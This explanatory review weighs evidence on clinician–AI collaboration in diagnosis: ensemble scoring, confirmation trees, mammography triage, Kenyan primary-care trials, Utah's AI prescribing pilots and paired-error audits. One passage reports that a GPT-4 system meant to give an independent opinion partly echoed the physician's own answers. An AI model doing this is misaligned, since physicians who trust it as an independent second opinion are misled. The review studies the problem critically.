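*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested combining independent diagnoses on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, which also supplied the cases for Barabucci and colleagues' ensembles. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 for their five most probable diagnoses in each case. The physicians and the models did not see one another's answers.

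To combine the lists, a program matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology that groups synonyms under one code. This reduced about 64,000 different wordings to about 18,000 concepts. The program then scored each diagnosis *d* with the same rank-based points that Barabucci and colleagues used, but multiplied each source's points by a weight:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{r_i(d)}$$

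Here *r*ᵢ(*d*) is the position of diagnosis *d* on the list from source *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that source's weight, based on its accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

Suppose a model has a weight of 1.4 and a physician a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism third, and the physician lists only pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia scores 1.4, but pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 1.4/3, or about 1.47, and wins. The physician's diagnosis beats the more accurate model's first choice only because the model also listed it.

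Groups that mixed physicians and models did best. One physician combined with one model was more accurate than either alone, and adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the result slightly. Adding a physician improved every model, but the best one least.

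### Missing the same diagnosis without making the same mistake

The mixed groups did well because physicians and models often missed different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their five-item lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases and usually ranked it first. The pooled list from five physicians included it in 55% to 65% of those cases.

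Still, doctors and models missed the same cases more often than they would have by chance. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often neither listed the correct diagnosis:

| Pair | Human side misses | Model misses | Both miss | Both would miss if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician and the best model | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| One physician and the weakest model | 49% | 54% | 34% | 26% |
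| Five physicians and the best model | 22% | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| Five physicians and the weakest model | 22% | 54% | 19% | 12% |

Clinicians and AI can make the same errors, probably in part because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a model trained on medical text written by people may also pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. They cite a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

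However, two judges can both miss a diagnosis but name different wrong diseases. When a physician's and a model's first choices were both wrong, they matched less often than when two models were both wrong, and less often than physicians' and models' first choices matched overall. Different wrong answers produce a visible disagreement, which could prompt someone to look again.

This advantage depends on the question being open-ended. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses can easily differ, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

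The benefit may be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so very common and straightforward problems may be under-represented, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as a likely upper limit. The five models are also well out of date. Newer ones will miss fewer diagnoses, and this study doesn't show whether a physician would still list about a third of the ones they miss.

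### A second clinician as tiebreaker

Collecting several doctors' opinions on every patient is expensive. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method for yes-or-no decisions, the hybrid confirmation tree. A clinician and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician makes the final decision, also without advice from the AI.

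This is a majority vote among two clinicians and an AI, except that nobody consults the second clinician when the first two votes have already decided the result. If each clinician is right with probability *p*_H, the AI is right with probability *p*_AI and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

$$\pi = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second clinician sides with that one. With clinicians who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the result is:

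| First clinician | AI | Share of cases | Tiebreak needed | Ends with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | No | 56.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 14% | Yes | 9.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | Yes | 16.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | No | 0% |
| **Total** | | 100% | 38% | **82.6%** |

The tree does better than either the clinician or the AI, but it requires a second clinician in 38% of cases. It also exposes most of the AI's mistakes. The AI is wrong in 20% of all cases, and the first clinician disputes its answer in 14% and leaves it unchallenged in 6%. A disputed mistake can still go uncorrected, because the tiebreaker may side with the AI.

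### What the tree gains and loses compared with advice

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions seen during colonoscopy, and together they involved 150 clinicians. In most of the others, laypeople did tasks such as spotting deepfake videos or predicting whether an offender would be rearrested.

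The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.73 to 5.27. The two methods differed most in how they handled disagreements:

| Disagreement | With advice | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | Person switches to the AI's answer in 34% of cases | Tiebreaker chooses the AI's answer in 71% |
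| AI wrong, first person right | Person keeps the right answer in 80% of cases | Tiebreaker chooses the right answer in 47% |

People who had already formed a view tended to stick to it, which made them hard to mislead but also led them to ignore most of the correct advice. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend, so the tree used far more of the AI's correct judgments. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree was more accurate overall.

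A hospital that mainly wants protection from the AI's mistakes therefore has reason to be wary of the 4.45-point gain, because the tree that produces it catches fewer of those mistakes. The tiebreakers' 47% is also lower than their usual accuracy, probably because the cases the AI gets wrong are often misleading for people too. Ensembles of models are limited for the same reason.

If we put the observed rates into the earlier example, with the tiebreakers performing as they did in the data, the tree's accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 79.6% and advice would reach 75.4%. The gap between the two is close to the one that Berger and colleagues measured, but the tree would no longer be better than the AI alone.

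The result is also uncertain because nobody in the study actually served as a tiebreaker. The researchers paired answers that people had already given without the AI, and used the second person's answer whenever the first person disagreed with the AI. A real tiebreaker would probably know that the case was in dispute and might examine it more carefully. They might also assume that the AI or their colleague was usually right. The experiments on deferral found that clinicians' behavior can change when they know how a case reached them, so the method needs to be tested with people acting as tiebreakers.

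The arrangement also takes more staff. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person as tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving this role for the most skilled people, such as senior doctors, who would see only the disputed cases. In the example, a tiebreaker who is right 90% of the time would raise the tree's accuracy from 82.6% to 90.2%. In the five datasets that allowed a comparison, low performers' decisions were 17 points more accurate with a highly accurate tiebreaker than with advice, but about one point less accurate when the tiebreaker was another low performer.

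Explaining the AI's advice did not generally close the gap. Of the 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was clearly better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time, so their tiebreaks were close to random. For dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the tree added about three points.

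### Does it help for the clinician to answer first?

A hospital may want to keep the AI as an adviser but ask clinicians to record their own view before seeing its advice, so that their initial judgment is independent. The evidence on whether this improves final decisions is mixed, and one trial found a less obvious problem, that the clinician's answer influenced the AI.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians, who worked on up to six cases based on real patients. Some saw a customized GPT-4's analysis first. The others answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised their work. In both groups, the system could produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and critiquing each one.

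| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect care, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The 75% baseline is the average score of the other physicians' first answers, before they revised them with the AI. No group reconsidered the case without the AI, so some of the seven-point improvement after revision may have come from thinking again. Revision raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

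The system was supposed to give an independent opinion in both arms. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett and colleagues, quotes the model's instruction to analyze the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the text the model received already included the physician's answers, and the person running the sessions noticed that the model seemed to be using them.

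The researchers then checked a random sample of 58 cases. The model's supposedly independent list included all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case 48% of the time when the model had received that physician's answers, but only 3% of the time when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

With 29 cases in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference is too large to dismiss. A physician who reads that the AI "also" suspects pulmonary embolism may take this as an independent second opinion when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answer. The simplest fix is probably for the system to send the model the case alone, save its answer, and only then add the physician's answer for comparison.

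Seeing clinicians' answers can also improve a model's own. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which pooled input from physicians improved the models' ranking of possible diagnoses. A hospital could save the model's first answer as an independent check, then show the model the physicians' views to get a second answer that might be more accurate.

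Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared the two orders on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Their system, PULSE, combines a medical language model with searches of published research. On its own, PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 66% for one senior specialist, 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents.

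Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Their final answers were right in 48% to 56% of cases. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start and got 45% to 62% right. Average accuracy was similar, but the physicians who answered first agreed with the AI much more closely in the end. The correlation between a physician being right and the AI being right was 0.72 to 0.88 in that group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 among those who saw the output from the start.

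The published figures imply that this agreement left almost no protection from the AI's errors. PULSE was wrong on 35 of the 82 cases. The physicians who answered before seeing its output each got at most three of those 35 right in their final answers, and at least one got none right. Those who saw the output from the start each got between three and 14 right.

Answering first did not necessarily cause this. The researchers did not assign physicians to the two groups at random, the groups were tiny, and they report that physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from PULSE. The first group had probably missed most of those 35 diagnoses to begin with. But the result shows that recording an independent answer achieves little if the hospital then acts only on the revised one. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with models that consult one another, whose first votes predicted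 error better than their final ones.

A broader analysis also supports showing the AI's output early if the goal is average accuracy. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of a study that combined data from 52 clinical experiments. Clinicians gained more when they reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. The stubbornness that Berger and colleagues observed could explain why judging first helped less, because someone who has committed to an answer is less likely to accept a correction. The result may not count against combining independent judgments, since that doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

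### What does the clinician add when the model is far more accurate?

All these arrangements assume that a clinician and a model do better together than apart, but the evidence is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published by mid-2025, but could combine only two or three for any one outcome. In two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians alone, but by their estimate the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. For diagnostic accuracy alone, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the models helped. In studies that also tested the model by itself, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

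Models have since become much stronger. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests in a simulated case before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

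MAI-DxO is itself a consultation between copies of one model. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, a 2026 article by the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes the five roles. One copy keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one chooses tests, one watches costs, one checks for inconsistencies, and one looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favor. In one case, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach-bypass surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

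The comparison with physicians needs some care because those in the study worked alone. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that such difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. He also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and a smaller part from the five-role arrangement. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

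But an earlier study had a similar result. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes that study, published in *Science*, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The cases included real emergency department patients.

One answer is that when the gap is this wide, a general physician's vote adds little and can make the result worse. As in a vote among models, two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. If clinicians are right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, the confirmation tree is right 88.9% of the time, about six points less often than the AI alone. With independent errors, the AI alone is better whenever

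$$\frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}} > \left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2$$

For clinicians who are right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%. A better tiebreaker raises that point considerably:

| AI alone | Tree, both clinicians right 70% of the time | Tree, tiebreaker right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 95.3% |

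A hospital could also give the stronger judge more weight. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* did this with scans of the structure that connects the two halves of the brain. The model's score counted for 70% when the clinician was junior and 50% when senior. With senior clinicians, the combination was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone and an average of 97% for the model alone. The comparison used 100 selected cases, so these differences amount to about one case each. As a model improves, the most accurate combination gives it more weight, until the clinician's opinion almost never changes the result.

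A less accurate clinician can still be valuable if they know something the model doesn't. Most of the physicians in the study by Zöller and colleagues were less accurate than most of the models, yet they supplied about a third of the diagnoses that the models missed. Physicians can also examine the patient, notice that a recorded symptom is wrong, or learn which treatments the patient would accept. A written simulation tests little of this. Berger and colleagues add that a person, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision. That is a good reason to keep a human in charge, but responsibility alone doesn't make the decision more accurate.

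Both answers can be right, because a clinician who shouldn't outvote the model may still help show when it is wrong. Suppose the physicians and MAI-DxO made independent errors on the hard cases and never gave the same wrong diagnosis. They would agree on 30 of every 100 cases and be right on all 30. The other 70 would include all 17 of the system's errors.

So agreement would be very reassuring, even though the physician was right only 36% of the time. Disagreement would be much less informative, since the system would still be right in 53 of the 70 disputes and the physician in only six. Asking another general physician to settle the disputes would usually make things worse. Consulting a specialist or ordering a further test would be more sensible, especially where the two diagnoses call for different treatments.

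Real results would be less tidy, because physicians and models tend to find the same cases hard and will sometimes name the same wrong disease. The published accuracy figures for MAI-DxO don't show how many of its errors the physicians would have avoided. That number would be a better measure of the value of a second opinion than the gap between 83% and 36%.

Clinicians and AI can also divide the cases between them. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team gave 227 radiologists AI advice on chest X-rays. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. He proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are uncertain.

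This would avoid many pointless disputes, but it brings back the original problem, because no clinician sees the case if the AI is confident and wrong. An independent reading by a clinician could reveal the error if the clinician doesn't make the same one, but the hospital would have to collect such readings also on cases where the AI appears sure.

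## What has been tested in real care, and how can a hospital check that oversight works?

Large randomized trials have now tested two ways of dividing work between clinicians and AI. In Swedish breast screening, an AI score was used to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, and screening found more cancers with far fewer readings. In Kenyan clinics, a language model checked clinicians' decisions and improved their quality, but it didn't measurably reduce treatment failures. Neither trial was designed to test calibration or count the AI's confident mistakes, so a hospital that wants to know whether its own oversight catches such mistakes has to measure that itself.

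### One radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) put into practice something close to the deferral that the CoDoC study simulated. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, as in Britain. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on almost 106,000 women whom the trial randomly assigned to either that routine or AI-supported screening.

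In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

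Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's later results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This count is the trial's closest measure of missed cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
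|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is a very good result for a system that cut the reading work by 44%, but the gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, for instance at the next screening round, or perhaps never. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that low-grade tumors confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This suggests that much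 of the early detection is probably useful, but longer follow-up is needed to show how much.

Transpara's score, which determined whether a second radiologist read an examination, was a ranking rather than a probability. The software was set to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. Hernström and colleagues call this calibration, but a score of 10 means only that an examination is among the riskiest, and they don't compare the scores with a predicted frequency of cancer. The ranking was enough for triage, but its cut-off shifted in use, and only 7.2% of examinations scored 10 instead of the intended tenth. If the shift went the other way, a hospital would need more second readings than it had planned for.

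At least one radiologist read every examination, so a low score could never clear a woman by itself. Radiologists didn't simply follow high scores either, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%. But the researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. This approach deliberately uses the tendency that causes automation bias. The overall rates can't show how often a low score led the only reader to miss a visible cancer.

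The benefit also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it more. More trust helps detection as long as the program is right.

Other screening trials divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was at least as good, within the study's margin. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review pools these results with MASAI's but advises against using the pooled figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.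 That advice seems right, and it applies even more strongly to language models.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognize patterns in images. It does one narrow task and scores every examination on the same scale, which researchers could check against thousands of known outcomes before the trial. A language model answers open-ended questions in text, and its stated confidence usually ranks its answers much less reliably. MASAI is therefore strong evidence for triage by a well-tested image score but very weak evidence for triage by a language model's confidence.

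### A language model that checks the clinician

In the largest test of a language model in routine care, the usual roles were reversed: the clinician decided first, and the model checked whether the decision needed a second look. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff are among the authors.

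Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran in the background of the electronic record. Whenever a clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviewed the record so far and returned a color. Green meant no concerns. Yellow showed a bell icon that the clinician could open or ignore, and red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Whether a problem was flagged for human attention thus depended on the model's own judgment of how serious it was. Penda set the threshold in the prompt by defining each color and giving examples. For instance, missing vital signs had to trigger a red alert, but an incomplete medical history did not, because early versions had produced too many warnings about incomplete histories.

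Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of the records. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Korom and colleagues did not measure calibration in the strict sense, since a color carries no stated probability. But they did compare the final color with the physicians' ratings, which is more than most studies of deployed tools offer. These are the shares of records with a clinically meaningful error:

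| Final color | History | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colors ranked diagnoses and treatments in the right order but were useless for tests. The physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green check mark. False greens like these matter more than false reds to a hospital that wants to catch confident mistakes.

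The true rate is uncertain, because physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They also judged only the record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look somewhat better than it was.

The alerts did little until Penda's managers pushed clinicians to act on them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The model would have shown a red alert in about the same share of visits by clinicians without the tool. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

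That campaign carries a risk, because ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for resolving alerts even when the model is wrong. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so the policy is reasonable there. At a hospital with a less accurate tool, the same policy could train staff in automation bias.

Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group. In three of these cases, the tool had raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. In three others, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One of those patients received a drug that doctors should avoid in early pregnancy, and the clinician missed another's positive test for a stomach infection. In these cases the clinician and the tool made the same error, and nothing in the arrangement could reveal it at the time.

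### Better decisions, but no clear change in patients' health

A randomized trial of almost the same tool then ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) compared 52 clinical officers who had the tool with 51 who didn't. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

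Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the effect depends on this adjustment. The trial doesn't show that patients did better with AI, but it does make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

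Part of the difficulty is that most primary care patients recover anyway. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a study of rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect. Few hospitals could run a study that large, so they will have to judge oversight mostly by the errors it catches.

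A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts:

| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of these cases. The more common failure in this trial was that clinicians did not fully follow good advice, whereas the danger in many of the vignette experiments was that doctors would follow wrong advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial gave clinicians no incentives, which may explain some of the difference.

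Reviewing a sample of red alerts can show how often the tool raises a false alarm or gives bad advice, but not how often it shows green beside a dangerous plan. To find that out, a hospital would also have to draw a random sample of green cases and have physicians review them without seeing the color.

### Utah's staged review of prescriptions

In both trials, a clinician made every decision. Utah is testing an arrangement in which the AI decides and physicians gradually review less. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical medicines. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients need no in-person visit.

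Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first two stages, the patient's place in the queue triggers a review, regardless of how confident the AI is. This helps because reviewers also see cases in which the AI is confident and wrong. But only review in the first stage can stop a mistake before the patient receives the medicine, and in the last stage reviewers will never see most mistakes.

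An earlier Utah pilot uses similar stages for renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. In an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By October, Utah had nevertheless added three pilots to its program, which cover acne treatment, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

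### What error rate could these samples detect?

Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers recognize every mistake they see. The chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-e)^n$$

| True error rate | 20 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
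| 0.2% | 4% | 18% | 63% |

If an AI were wrong one time in 20, reviewers would almost certainly find at least one mistake in its first 100 patients. If it were wrong one time in 100, they would find none more than a third of the time. When reviewers find no mistakes, the highest error rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. That is about 3% after 100 patients, 1.2% after 250 and 0.6% after 500.

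Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm. It may well be low enough if the mistake is a mild skin cream that doesn't work. For a medicine that could injure the patient, it would allow up to six injuries per 1,000 patients. Mistakes that involve a rare combination of condition and treatment are the hardest to find. If one patient in 100 has a condition that rules out a treatment, and the AI overlooks it half the time, there is a 61% chance that no such mistake will occur in the first 100 patients.

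Weekly samples are better for tracking a steady error rate than for detecting a sudden change. Suppose physicians check 20 patients a week, and a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. The sample would then include at least one mistake in about 46% of weeks, up from about 10%. Because a mistake in a single week could easily have occurred at the old rate, it could take a month or more to be sure that the rate had risen, and the AI would continue to prescribe during that time.

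These figures also hold only if reviewers catch every mistake. If a physician recognizes only half of them, the error rate could be almost 6% even when the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 patients. A physician who sees the AI's prescription first may well approve it too readily, as clinicians did in many of the experiments.

A hospital could measure how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by planting known mistakes among the cases awaiting review, with a safeguard that keeps the affected prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own, but even a rough catch rate would be more informative than a count of approvals.

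### Counting the errors that clinician and model share

Sampling the AI's decisions shows how often it is wrong, but not whether the clinicians who are supposed to catch its errors would have made the same ones. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit that a hospital can run on its own cases before it adopts a model.

Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard they agreed on beforehand. Penda's software already had a "shadow mode" that ran the model without showing clinicians the result, so the technical part can be fairly simple, but determining the right answer for every case is expensive.

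Every case falls into one of four groups. In the researchers' hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the counts are:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, which is 2.1 times as many, so the hospital can't treat the two as independent checks.

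The table also shows something more encouraging that can't be seen in the ratio. Clinicians working alone were right in 60 of the 75 cases the model got wrong, and the model was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians got wrong. If the hospital sent every disagreement to a second clinician who judged independently, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, at least 140 of the 1,000 cases would need a second opinion. Of the 15 cases that both the model and the first clinician got wrong, any where they gave the same wrong answer would not be sent.

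Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. This is probably too strict as a general rule. In the rough estimates from Zöller and colleagues' data, every pairing of physicians and models exceeded that ratio, although the mixed groups were more accurate than either alone. A worse model can also have a lower ratio. A model that was wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the clinicians, would pass but share 19 errors per 1,000 cases with them instead of 15. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, and a hospital would do best to set a separate limit on the absolute number of shared errors, especially serious ones.

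The audit they describe also leaves out the model's confidence in each answer, which the hospital could record in one more column. It could then count how many of the 75 errors would have passed its confidence threshold, and how many of those the clinicians would have made too. Neither deferral nor independent review would catch the errors in that second group.

A good audit result on paper shows only what Amoei and colleagues call rescue potential. They recommend that the hospital repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, to account for automation bias. The Kenyan trial shows the opposite problem, in which a clinician doesn't accept the model's correction.

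### How many cases an audit needs

Shared errors are rare, so an audit of 1,000 cases gives only a rough estimate of their rate. In the example, the 15 shared errors are compatible with a true rate from 0.9% to 2.5%. That range is narrow enough to rule out independence, but too wide to tell whether the overlap is slightly or greatly above what independent errors would produce.

Proving that overlap is low takes far more cases, because the 1.2 rule requires the whole plausible range to lie below the threshold. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A small hospital could not collect that many adjudicated cases. Several hospitals with similar patients and the same model might pool theirs, but the result would be less specific to each hospital.

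If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, 1,000 cases should include about ten events on average. Amoei and colleagues call this a minimum for detecting the problem at all. Splitting ten events by specialty or type of patient would leave very few in each group to compare. A hospital can learn more from the same effort by deliberately including more high-risk cases, as long as it weights them correctly when estimating the overall rate.

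### What a model update changes

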